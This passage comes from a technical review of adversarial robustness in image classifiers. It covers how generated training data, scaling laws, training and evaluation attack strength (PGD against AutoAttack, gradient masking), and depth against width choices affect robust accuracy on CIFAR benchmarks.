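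Extra data can also change which training method looks best. MART, a relative of TRADES that treats misclassified images differently, beat plain adversarial training by 1.13 points without extra data but trailed by 0.16 points with it. TRADES led plain adversarial training by about a point in both cases.

### Images from a generative model

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, replaced the outside photographs with samples from a generative model that had itself seen only the CIFAR-10 training set. They train the generative model and a non-robust classifier $g$ on the 50,000 original images, sample a large set of new images, label them with $g$, and then train the robust network on both sets:

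$$\min_\theta\; \rho\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{train}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big] + (1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),g(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of original images in the mix. At $\rho = 1$ this is ordinary adversarial training.

Generated images help even though the generator adds no information that was not already in the training set, because they give the network new places at which its predictions have to be stable. They don't have to look realistic. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues fitted a multivariate Gaussian distribution to the 5,000 images of each class and drew 100,000 samples from each, which look like coloured blurs. When these samples made up a fifth of the training mix, the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 rose by 0.93 points, about as much as from doubling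 its width. The samples helped at every share of original images between 50% and 90%.

Their explanation depends on the network's capacity. A network with limited capacity must use some of it to fit whatever it trains on, so the generated images should follow the true distribution closely. A network with unlimited capacity could fit irrelevant samples and still have enough capacity for the realistic ones. It only needs $g$ to label realistic images correctly and the generator to produce such images at least occasionally, while almost never producing images that fool $g$. If this is right, poor generated data should harm small networks more than large ones.

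Better generators helped much more. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues reached 66.10% with samples from a denoising diffusion model (DDPM), which turns random noise into an image through many small steps. The earlier WRN-70-16 had reached 57.14% without extra data and 65.87% with real extra images. Training also lasted ten times as many epochs as for the earlier network, so the 8.96-point gain over the version without extra data isn't due to data alone. Still, the generated images removed the need for the Tiny Images collection, which its owners had withdrawn over offensive images. The RobustBench leaderboard lists networks trained this way as using no external data.

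The same group revisited data augmentation, which Rice and colleagues had found less useful than early stopping. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found that augmentation substantially raises robust accuracy when combined with weight averaging. They reached 60.07% without external data, 2.93 points above the previous best. Generated images seem to make augmentation redundant. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) tried five augmentation schemes on top of a million generated images, and none improved on simple crops and flips. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, lowered robust accuracy by 0.54 points.

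### Number of images, training length and image quality

Wang and colleagues mainly replaced the DDPM with a newer diffusion model, EDM, and kept most of the existing training pipeline. They then varied one ingredient at a time. The following table shows what happened when they changed only the number of generated images, for a WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs (robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent):

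| Generated images | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 100,000 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 200,000 | 59.91 | 59.11 |
| 500,000 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
| 1 million | 63.35 | 63.50 |
| 5 million | 64.05 | 64.05 |
| 50 million | 64.53 | 64.51 |

Every epoch uses 50,000 images, whatever their source, so every run needs the same compute. The first million generated images add 8.98 points, and the next 49 million add only 1.18. Robust overfitting disappears at around half a million images, so an architecture study that reports final checkpoints is much more reliable if it uses generated data.

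Training four times as long with a larger batch raised the robust accuracy of Wang and colleagues' best WRN-28-10 with 50 million generated images from 64.53% to 67.17%. Longer training helps only when there is enough data. With 20 million images and a batch of 2,048, robust accuracy rose from 63.69% after 400 epochs to 65.66% after 800, 67.14% after 1,600 and 67.31% after 2,400. Without generated images, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered it from 54.57% to 53.13%, even at the best checkpoint. When a paper attributes its gain to "50 million images", most of that gain may come from the longer schedule that those images allow.

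The usual metric for image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the distribution of generated images is from that of real ones, so lower is better. When Wang and colleagues ran EDM for 5 sampling steps, the FID was 35.5 and the classifier's robust accuracy was 57.78%, 3.4 points higher than without generated images. With 20 steps, the FID fell to 1.8 and robust accuracy rose to 63.35%.

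However, FID does not capture everything that matters. EDM can generate images of a requested class, or generate images without a request and leave a classifier to label them. Classifier-labelled images with an FID of 1.96 gave 62.45%, while images of requested classes gave 62.81% despite a worse FID of 2.48, presumably because their labels are more accurate.

The best share of original images seems to fall as the added images improve. It was 80% with Gaussian blurs and 30% with Tiny Images or a million EDM samples. With five million EDM samples, Wang and colleagues prefer 20% over 30%, but the two differ by only 0.05 to 0.20 points, and the run-to-run spread is 0.12.

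Generated data also changes the best values of other settings. With five million generated images, raising the batch size from 128 to 2,048 at an unchanged learning rate improved robust accuracy from 63.90% to 65.50%. Without extra data, a similar change had hurt the networks of Pang and colleagues. Perhaps a network with plenty of data needs less regularisation, and so tolerates the weaker weight decay per epoch that comes with larger batches. The exact weight of the TRADES penalty, $\beta$, also matters less. With a million generated images, every whole-number value of $\beta$ from 3 to 8 came within about a third of a point of the best result. A study that adds generated images to a recipe tuned without them may therefore handicap all its networks, and not necessarily by the same amount.

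### Scaling laws for network size and data

With a fixed amount of compute, a laboratory can train a large network on few images or a small one on many. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, worked out the best balance by fitting a formula to more than two hundred training runs. They trained eight wide residual networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, using each image about once per network.

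Their main formula predicts the TRADES loss on attacked test images from the number of parameters $N$, the number of training images $D$ and the FID of those images, $F$. With the fitted values inserted, it is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

The first term is the loss due to the limited size of the network, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The second is the loss due to limited data, and it shrinks as the amount of data grows. The last term is the loss that remains however large the network and dataset are. Worse images increase this remaining loss and reduce the part that more images can remove. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to convert loss into robust accuracy, accuracy $= 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$. (This is accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually about one point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack.) With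 perfect images and unlimited size and data, the line gives 90%. With images from their best generator instead, which had an FID of 1.65, it gives about 84%.

Training compute is proportional to the product of model size $N$ and the amount of data $D$. Bartoldson and colleagues find that a training run takes about $7822\,ND$ floating-point operations, and a hand calculation gives nearly the same coefficient. In a wide residual network, the three stages hold weights in the ratio 1 : 4 : 16 and apply them at 1,024, 256 and 64 grid positions, so the average weight is used 146 times per image. Each use is a multiplication and an addition, and TRADES with a ten-step attack takes as much compute as 27 forward passes, which gives a coefficient of $146 \times 2 \times 27 = 7884$.

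Minimising the loss for a fixed budget $C$ then gives

$$N^* \propto C^{0.48}, \qquad D^* \propto C^{0.52}$$

so ten times the compute should buy a network about three times as large and a little over three times as many images. This holds for good images. With the worst generator, a cruder method that reads the best settings directly off the training curves gave exponents of 0.73 and 0.27, so most of any additional compute should go into the network. That agrees with the argument of Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues that limited capacity and poor images are a bad combination.

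By this standard, the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its compute budget. The formula gave a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters, trained on about 3.4 times as many images for the same compute. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. The smaller network is also deeper and was trained on images from better generators, so size alone may not explain the difference. But when Bartoldson and colleagues trained other sizes at this budget, robust accuracy fell as the networks grew. So larger networks can be more robust when the training set and training length are fixed, but may not be when compute is fixed.

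A network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more compute to reach the same loss. With a larger compute budget, a WRN-94-16 trained on 500 million images reached 73.71% robust accuracy.

The formula is limited as a guide to architecture. All eight networks were wide residual networks, and the formula includes only their parameter counts, so it doesn't distinguish a deep network from a wide one of the same size. Bartoldson and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and batch size to the amount of data, but they used the same TRADES penalty of 5 and the same weight decay for every network. Wu and colleagues had found that wider networks need a larger penalty. If that still applies with this much data, the formula underestimates how robust large networks can be.

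$D$ also combines variety with training length, because each image appears about once. According to the formula, going from 5 to 50 million images should add 6.7 points. The same increase added half a point in Wang and colleagues' table, where training length was fixed.

### Whether data makes size more valuable

The formula adds its three terms, so it contains no interaction between model size and data. Replacing a WRN-28-10 with a WRN-70-16 lowers the first term by 0.039 whatever the value of $D$, which corresponds to 2.9 points of robust accuracy. If the formula were exactly right, an architecture study would measure the same benefit from size with any amount of data.

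Several papers trained both networks. The table shows their results under AutoAttack, in per cent. It includes results that Wang and colleagues list for *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), an earlier paper from the group of Gowal and Rebuffi:

| Source | Added images | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues (2020) | Real | 62.80 | 65.88 | 3.08 |
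| *Fixing Data Augmentation* | 1 million, DDPM | 60.73 | 64.20 | 3.47 |
| Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues | 100 million, DDPM | 63.38 | 66.11 | 2.73 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 million, EDM | 63.35 | 65.54 | 2.19 |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million, EDM | 67.17 | 70.69 | 3.52 |

The average gain is 3.0 points, close to the prediction. The last two rows are the only ones in which a single paper varies the amount of data, and the gain grows by 1.33 points between them. If single runs vary by 0.12 points, that increase is more than five standard errors. On CIFAR-100, the same change in the amount of data raised the gain from 3.04 to 3.84 points.

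The two networks trained with 50 million images used different recipes, though. The large one trained for 2,000 epochs with batches of 1,024, and the small one for 1,600 epochs with batches of 2,048. Other runs by Wang and colleagues suggest that these differences matter little. Training for 400 fewer epochs lowers the small network's result by about 0.1 points, and using larger batches raises it by perhaps 0.2.

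A more serious problem is that both networks trained at least four times as long on the 50 million images as on the one million. The larger network may have gained from the longer training rather than from the extra data. Two methods that both used a million DDPM images hint at the same explanation, though they differ in more than training length. *Fixing Data Augmentation* trained for 800 epochs and gained 3.47 points from a larger network. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), which Wang and colleagues also list, trained for 400 epochs and gained 2.23.

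Other pairs don't show this growth. Under a threat model that limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, Wang and colleagues gained 1.18 points from a larger model with a million images and 1.23 with 50 million. Between the two DDPM rows of the table, the gain shrinks by 0.74 points as the data grows a hundredfold.

Bartoldson and colleagues saw an interaction but left it out of the fit. Their smallest networks underfitted the largest sets of good images and had higher losses than the formula predicts. They therefore excluded runs that combined fewer than 100 million parameters, more than 10 million images and an FID below 10. A WRN-28-10 with 50 million EDM images meets all three conditions. Putting the excluded runs back changed the fitted values only slightly, which suggests that the departure from the formula is small for most of the sizes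 they tested.

Once a small network can no longer make use of more data, adding data probably increases the advantage of a larger network, by about a point for the two sizes most papers use. Confirming this would require training both networks on several amounts of data with training length held fixed, which nobody seems to have done. The benefit of size also may not carry over to other fields. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that larger language models are not consistently more robust than smaller ones.

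Diffusion models have begun to supply more than training images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains classifiers on generated images while also aligning their internal representations with those of the diffusion model, and reports consistent improvements across datasets. Two networks could therefore train on the same generated images and still differ in how much they learned from the generator.

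## Attack strength in training and in evaluation

Two networks can share their data, schedule and regularisation but be trained against attacks of different strength, and training against a weaker attack produces a less robust network. Researchers also use attacks to measure robustness after training. If those attacks are weak, they overstate robustness, more for some architectures than for others.

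### The number of training steps

Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with between 1 and 16 attack steps, using larger steps when there were fewer of them (all in per cent):

| Attack steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.31 | 33.48 | 41.79 |
| 2 | 87.84 | 47.75 | 53.93 |
| 4 | 87.98 | 47.91 | 55.49 |
| 8 | 86.32 | 50.05 | 57.93 |
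| 10 | 84.85 | 50.80 | 58.41 |
| 16 | 85.90 | 51.31 | 58.87 |

Increasing the training attack from four steps to ten adds 2.89 points of robust accuracy without extra data, about three times what the same study gained by doubling the network's width. Going from ten steps to sixteen adds 0.51 points and needs about 55% more compute. This smaller gain is uncertain because the sixteen-step result, 51.31%, is the better of two runs, while the ten-step result, 50.80%, is an average over ten runs.

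The one-step result does not establish the limit of one-step training. Pang and colleagues reached 44.06% on a WRN-34-10 with the one-step method FastAT. Gowal and colleagues warn that, without special care, training with fewer than seven steps often yields networks with misleading gradients. Catastrophic overfitting early in the run would explain why even the best checkpoint had a clean accuracy of only 70.31%, but the paper doesn't report whether or when it occurred.

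Large networks are the slowest to train, so researchers may be tempted to train them with fewer attack steps. If the effects of network size and step count add up, a WRN-28-20 trained with four steps would score almost two points lower than a WRN-28-10 trained with ten. This experiment used only one network size, so it is unclear whether large networks need more steps than small ones.

### Larger bounds and attacks that stop early

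The training attack can also have a larger bound than the test attack. Gowal and colleagues raised the training bound by 10% and 20% and still tested at 8/255 (robust accuracy in per cent):

| Training bound | Plain | TRADES | Plain, extra data | TRADES, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 50.80 | 51.91 | 58.41 | 59.45 |
| 8.8/255 | 51.65 | 52.80 | 58.72 | 59.21 |
| 9.6/255 | 51.81 | 52.50 | 58.77 | 58.64 |

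Without extra data, a 20% larger bound brings plain adversarial training level with standard TRADES. Gowal and colleagues say in their main text that TRADES does not benefit in the same way, but it gains 0.89 points at 8.8/255, about as much as plain training. The larger bound fails to help TRADES only when extra data is used. They suggest that TRADES may gain less because it already controls the balance between clean and robust accuracy. If the bound shifts that balance, the best training bound may depend on a network's width, as the best TRADES penalty did for Wu and colleagues. Testing this would require an experiment with several widths.

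Some methods weaken the training attack on purpose. Two of the 21 methods in the survey by Pang and colleagues stop it early, each by a rule of its own. Pang and colleagues tested one of these rules, which ends the attack on an image soon after the network first misclassifies it. The network then trains on images that are only just across the decision boundary. The rule allows one more step after the first mistake from a set epoch onwards and another from a later epoch. They tried three pairs of epochs. These are the ranges of the three results (in per cent):

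| | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full attack | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| ResNet-18, stopped early | 85.67 to 86.56 | 52.65 to 53.22 | 45.96 to 46.60 |
| WRN-34-10, full attack | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| WRN-34-10, stopped early | 88.25 to 88.81 | 55.49 to 56.41 | 49.44 to 50.19 |

Clean accuracy rises by 2 to 4 points, while robust accuracy falls by at most about one point under PGD-10 but by 1.9 to 2.8 points under AutoAttack. Testing only with PGD-10 would therefore make the trade-off look better than it is. Gradually increasing the perturbation bound over the first 10 to 20 epochs is much less harmful and changed AutoAttack accuracy by less than half a point in both networks.

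### Why AutoAttack finds more than PGD

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, describe a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. AutoAttack runs four attacks in order:

1. a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss
2. the same version of PGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR)
3. a targeted version of FAB, the search for the smallest successful perturbation
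4. Square, the gradient-free random search

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image therefore counts as robust only if it survives all four.

The DLR loss guards against a weakness of cross-entropy. The formula that Pang and colleagues give for it is equivalent to

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{c\neq y} s_c - s_y}{s_{(1)} - s_{(3)}}$$

where $s_c$ is the network's score for class $c$, $y$ is the correct class, and $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest of all the scores. The loss is negative while the network is right and positive once another class overtakes the correct one.

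Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 leaves its predictions unchanged, so the network is no more robust. But if the correct class led by 5, it now leads by 500, and the other classes have probabilities of about $e^{-500}$ or less. 32-bit arithmetic rounds these to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then exactly zero, and PGD stays at its starting point. The factor of 100 cancels in the DLR loss, so an attack that uses this loss works as well as it did on the original network.

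Running PGD for longer is a poor substitute for this variety. Pang and colleagues attacked the same ResNet-18 in several ways, with five random starts for each PGD attack:

| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| PGD-10, cross-entropy | 53.58 |
| PGD-1000, cross-entropy | 52.41 |
| PGD-1000, C&W loss | 50.58 |
| AutoAttack | 48.51 |

Taking a hundred times as many attack steps lowers measured robustness by 1.17 points. Switching to the C&W loss, which compares the correct class with its nearest rival, lowers it by another 1.83, and AutoAttack lowers it by 2.07 more. Many architecture papers use PGD-20, which has the same loss as the first two attacks in the table, so it probably overestimates this network's robustness by four or five points.

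### Gradient masking

A network shows gradient masking when weak gradient attacks fail because its gradients are misleading, even though adversarial examples exist. The multiplied scores above are an artificial case, but Gowal and colleagues found a real one when they trained a WRN-70-16 with extra data and MART, the relative of TRADES. It scored 71.08% under PGD-20 and 60.63% under their stronger attacks. PGD-20 therefore missed an adversarial example within the permitted bound for about a thousand of the 10,000 test images.

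The best WRN-70-16 in the same study, trained with TRADES, weight averaging and SiLU, scored 67.16% under PGD-40 and 65.87% under the stronger attacks. The MART network scored about 4 points higher than this under the weaker attacks but more than 5 points lower under the stronger ones, where it also fell below the best WRN-28-10 with extra data (62.76%). A table based on PGD-20 would therefore have shown a large gain for the larger network that didn't exist.

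Gowal and colleagues call this an extreme case, but they find that MART tends to cause milder masking too. This fits the results of Huang and colleagues, who trained four sizes of wide residual network with TRADES and with MART. MART led by 1.4 to 2.1 points under PGD-20, but the two methods were within half a point at every size under the C&W attack.

The loss in the training attack can cause masking as well. Gowal and colleagues replaced the usual loss with the margin loss, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct one. They then tested the networks with a PGD-40 attack that also used the margin loss, and with their stronger attacks (WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 only, in per cent):

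| Training method | Loss in the training attack | PGD-40 | Stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Cross-entropy | 53.87 | 50.80 |
| Plain | Margin | 54.72 | 48.79 |
| TRADES | Kullback–Leibler | 53.85 | 51.91 |
| TRADES | Margin | 54.47 | 51.28 |

The margin loss seems to improve robustness under PGD-40, but it reduces it under the stronger attacks. With extra data, the gap between the two tests grew to 6.35 points for plain training with the margin loss. These networks were trained against much the same attack as PGD-40, which is one reason to test with attacks that differ from the one used in training. The same applies to the attack used to select the checkpoint, since using a weak one may result in choosing the checkpoint with the most gradient masking.

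Every network in the table loses accuracy under a stronger attack, so a drop alone doesn't prove gradient masking. Warning signs are an unusually large drop, or a gradient-free attack that succeeds where gradient attacks fail, since it should be at a disadvantage. Croce and colleagues describe a defence with a published robust accuracy of 52.4% that fell to 18.50% under AutoAttack. Square, AutoAttack's gradient-free attack, had found many adversarial examples that the three gradient attacks missed. Croce and colleagues reran Square with 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning in such cases.

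### Rankings that depend on the test attack

PGD-20 overstates some networks' robustness more than others', which can distort the gaps between architectures and potentially their ranking. Huang and colleagues trained twelve networks with the same TRADES recipe and tested them with both PGD-20 and AutoAttack, three runs each. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 3.7 to 5.3 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20. RobNet-large-v2, which came from an automated architecture search, fell from 52.79% to 47.48%, and WRN-28-10 fell from 55.90% to 51.66%. WRN-28-10's lead therefore grew from 3.1 to 4.2 points.

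Only one of the 66 pairs changed order between PGD-20 and AutoAttack. RACL, another network from an automated search, was 0.08 points ahead of WRN-28-10 under PGD-20 and 0.29 behind under AutoAttack, and both gaps are within the noise. PGD-20 therefore ranks architectures fairly well for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-100 nine pairs changed order. The following table has some of the networks involved, including AdvRush, a third product of automated search (robust accuracy in per cent):

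| Network | Parameters (millions) | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRush | 32.6 | 30.40 | 26.16 | 25.27 |
| RACL | 32.5 | 30.38 | 26.65 | 25.65 |
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 | 29.91 | 26.22 | 25.26 |
| WRN-46-14 | 128 | 30.03 | 27.27 | 26.28 |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 29.76 | 27.20 | 26.12 |

AdvRush beats a WRN-70-16, which has eight times as many parameters, by 0.64 points under PGD-20 but loses to it by 0.85 points under AutoAttack. Both differences are at least four standard errors, although three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. The reversal matters for the argument about architecture because the PGD-20 result alone suggests that a clever design can make up for a great deal of size.

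The measured effect of network size also depends on the attack. From WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, robust accuracy falls by 0.15 points under PGD-20 but rises by 0.86 points under AutoAttack. Wu and colleagues had seen something similar on CIFAR-10, where their widest network trailed a narrower one under PGD but led under three other attacks.

Pang and colleagues compared WRN-34-10 with the wider WRN-34-20 nine times using ReLU, with different training methods, weight decays, batch normalisation modes and bounds. In all nine, WRN-34-20 did better relative to WRN-34-10 under AutoAttack than under PGD-10, by half a point on average. For instance, with plain adversarial training and a weight decay of 0.0002, WRN-34-20 was 0.69 points behind under PGD-10 but 0.31 points ahead under AutoAttack. These are mostly single runs, and the pattern disappears in the comparisons that use Softplus, so it does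 not justify a correction factor.

In the CIFAR-100 table, the order already changes in the C&W column, so the problem seems to come mostly from the loss rather than the number of attacks. An attack can increase cross-entropy by lowering the probability of the correct class, even if the lost probability is spread over many other classes and none becomes more likely than the correct one. This can happen more easily with a hundred classes, and it may affect some architectures more than others.

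The C&W attack alone isn't a safe replacement for AutoAttack, though. On CIFAR-10, AdvRush leads WRN-46-14 by 0.62 points under PGD-20, trails by 0.92 under C&W and leads by 0.27 under AutoAttack. AdvRush's accuracy drops by only 0.37 points from C&W to AutoAttack, while every other network's drops by at least 1.25, so one of AdvRush's figures may be wrong.

The choice of attack can also change the size of a lead without reversing it. RobustResNet-A1, Huang and colleagues' own design, leads WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100 by 2.79 points under PGD-20 but by 1.49 under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the lead is about 2.8 points under both attacks. Much of the evidence on depth and width in the next section, including a grid of 125 networks, also relies on PGD-20.

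The recipe also changes how much weak attacks overestimate robustness. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on SVHN, the house-number dataset, with plain adversarial training and with their improved recipe. The improved recipe was ahead by 2.35 points under PGD-40 and by 6.75 points under the stronger attacks. An architecture study therefore can't use the gap between weak and strong attacks under one recipe to correct results from another.

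### Small mismatches in the bound and the test

The original TRADES code uses a bound of 0.031, which is 1.2% smaller than the 8/255 (about 0.0314) used in most other work. Pang and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 five times under each bound and got 54.28% accuracy at 0.031 and 53.94% at 8/255, a difference of 0.34 points or about three standard errors. Accuracy falls by 31.6 points between no perturbation and 8/255, or 3.9 points for each 1/255. The two bounds differ by 0.095/255, so if accuracy falls at a steady rate, the expected difference is 0.37 points, close to the measured one.

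A third of a point is negligible compared with the effect of weight decay, but not compared with that of width. The WRN-34-20 leads by 0.45 points at 8/255, and this lead would shrink to 0.11 points if only the narrow network had the smaller bound.

An attack stronger than AutoAttack can always lower the robust accuracy that AutoAttack reports. But for the top three entries that Croce and colleagues show from the early CIFAR-10 leaderboard, adding MultiTargeted, an attack that targets one wrong class after another, lowered robust accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.06 points.

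On CIFAR-100 the choice between strong tests matters more. For most experiments, Gowal and colleagues used their own combination of attacks, with MultiTargeted in place of FAB and Square. Their two WRN-70-16 networks had robust accuracies of 30.67% and 37.70% under this combination, and 30.03% and 36.88% under AutoAttack. Comparing two networks scored with different tests can therefore introduce an error of 0.8 points, almost as much as WRN-70-16 gained over WRN-28-10 in the table above.

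## Depth against width at a fixed budget

A researcher with the budget for a larger network has to decide whether to add layers or channels, and in which of the three stages. Three groups have tested these choices by training grids of wide residual networks, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Gowal and colleagues conclude that larger networks are more robust and that, at the same parameter count, deeper ones can do better than wider ones. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, conclude that extra parameters don't necessarily improve robustness but that shrinking the last stage does. Huang and colleagues, a separate team whose activation function tests appear above, find no substantial correlation between robustness and depth or width, but they do find a best balance between the two.

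Each group used one recipe throughout its grid, so comparisons within a grid are matched, but the recipes differ between groups. Gowal and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005, while the other two groups used 0.0002. The groups also differed in which budget they held fixed. The differences in recipe and budget probably explain much of the apparent conflict.

### Twelve sizes at the higher weight decay

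Gowal and colleagues trained every combination of four depths and three widths. The recipe was plain adversarial training with ten attack steps, ReLU, the multistep schedule and no weight averaging. The figures for WRN-28-10 are ten-run averages, and each of the others is the better of two runs. These were the robust accuracies under their strong combination of attacks, in per cent:

| Layers | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 | Width 10, extra data | Width 15, extra data | Width 20, extra data |
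|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80 | 51.79 | 51.78 | 58.41 | 59.81 | 59.90 |
| 34 | 51.18 | 51.12 | 52.91 | 58.52 | 59.61 | 60.90 |
| 40 | 51.89 | 52.18 | 53.19 | 59.47 | 60.44 | 60.97 |
| 46 | 52.02 | 52.74 | 53.24 | 59.40 | 60.56 | 61.14 |

Under this recipe, doubling the width from 10 to 20 helps at every depth, with and without extra data, by 0.98 to 2.38 points. Increasing the depth from 28 to 46 layers helps at every width, by 0.75 to 1.46 points.

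Gowal and colleagues compare depth with width using WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20, which both took about five hours to train. The networks have 147 and 146 million parameters, and both need about 21 billion multiplications per image. The deeper network's robust accuracy is 0.96 points higher without extra data and 0.66 points higher with it. Clean accuracy differs by less than 0.2 points in both cases, so the deeper network's advantage comes from keeping more of its correct predictions under attack.

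If single runs vary as much as the baseline did, the first lead is about three standard errors and the second about two. But WRN-28-20's score may be low by chance. It has almost twice as many parameters as WRN-28-15 and still scores 0.01 points lower without extra data. Averages over the whole grid depend less on any one network. On average, going from 28 to 46 layers gains 1.21 points with 1.8 times the parameters, while going from width 10 to 20 gains 1.31 points with four times the parameters. Each doubling of the parameter count therefore gains about 1.4 points through depth and about 0.65 through width.

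With extra data, the corresponding gains are 1.2 and 0.9 points. Depth still gains more, but its advantage shrinks from more than three standard errors to about one. Extra data may have made width more valuable, since doubling the width now gains 1.78 points on average instead of 1.31. This is weak evidence, because the increase is about two standard errors and batch size and training length changed along with the data.

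### How many blocks in each stage

Huang, Wang and colleagues studied where to place layers in a network by varying the depth of each stage of WRN-34-10, which has three stages of five blocks. They tried every combination of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks per stage, for a total of 125 networks. They trained the networks with plain adversarial training using PGD-10 for 100 epochs, with a weight decay of 0.0002 and learning-rate cuts at epochs 75 and 90. They tested the networks with PGD-20 and report no repeat runs.

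The best network was 9-7-1, meaning it had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the last. It had about half the parameters of the standard 5-5-5 network, which ranked 45th. Networks with around 20 million parameters differed by about 6 points, and some of them beat networks with more than 80 million. Huang, Wang and colleagues concluded that more parameters do not necessarily make a network more robust.

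Chance can't explain a spread of 6 points. When Huang and colleagues trained wide residual networks with a similar recipe, the run-to-run variation under PGD-20 averaged about 0.3 points. With that much variation, the luckiest of 125 equally good networks would score about 0.8 points above its true mean, which is enough to change the order of the best few but not to produce the overall pattern.

The parameter count, however, is a misleading way to match these networks. As explained at the start, a block in the last stage has sixteen times the parameters of one in the first but needs about the same arithmetic. The following networks all belong to the grid (the counts follow from the sizes of their convolutions):

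| Blocks per stage | Parameters (millions) | Multiplications per image (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1-1-3 | 22 | 1.9 |
| 1-9-1 | 22 | 4.7 |
| 9-7-1 | 22 | 7.6 |
| 5-5-5 | 46 | 6.6 |
| 9-9-9 | 85 | 12.3 |

The first three have the same number of parameters, but 9-7-1 does four times as much arithmetic as 1-1-3 and has more than three times as many blocks, so they are unlikely to be equally robust. Only seven networks in the grid exceed 80 million parameters, and all seven have nine blocks in the last stage, so the grid can't show whether 80 million parameters would help if they were distributed differently across the stages.

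The amount of arithmetic doesn't fully explain the results either, since the winning 9-7-1 beat 9-9-9, which needs about 60% more arithmetic and has at least as many blocks in every stage. Under this recipe, too many blocks in the last stage seems to reduce robustness. The five best networks all had only one or three blocks there. When Huang, Wang and colleagues varied one stage at a time and kept the other two at five blocks, removing blocks lowered robust accuracy in the first and second stages but raised it in the last.

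They found much the same for width. Narrowing either of the first two stages from 10 to 4 reduced robustness, but narrowing only the last stage to 4 raised accuracy under PGD-20 to 54.99%, from about 52% for the standard network. This is the paper's cleanest result because the narrowed network has 63% fewer parameters and needs about 28% less arithmetic, so a larger budget can't explain the gain.

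Narrowing the last stage helps only up to a point. Narrowing it further, to 2, hurt robustness, and removing it altogether left the network about 2 points below the standard one. Huang, Wang and colleagues also tried 25 combinations of the best depths and the best widths, and none beat the network whose only change was a narrower last stage.

Within a fixed shape, size helped again. They kept the widths in the proportion 10 : 10 : 4 and scaled all three together:

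| Widths | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 2.5, 1 | 1.07 | 80.61 | 50.90 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.27 | 84.31 | 54.07 |
| 10, 10, 4 | 17.05 | 87.00 | 54.99 |
| 15, 15, 6 | 38.33 | 87.68 | 55.33 |
| 20, 20, 8 | 68.12 | 88.12 | 55.35 |

Robust accuracy rises by 4.45 points from the smallest network to the largest, although nearly all of the gain comes before 17 million parameters. This suggests that, under this recipe, adding parameters to the last stage of a standard network barely improves robust accuracy or even lowers it. The table is hard to reconcile with a general claim that parameters don't help.

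### A smaller last stage or stronger regularisation

All of these sweeps used a weight decay of 0.0002. Pang and colleagues gained 3.47 points on the same WRN-34-10 by raising the decay to 0.0005, also with plain adversarial training. Narrowing the last stage gained about 3 points, though under a weaker attack. A standard WRN-34-10 has about three quarters of its parameters in that stage, so narrowing it may partly substitute for weight decay. If so, a network trained with the higher decay would benefit less from the narrowing.

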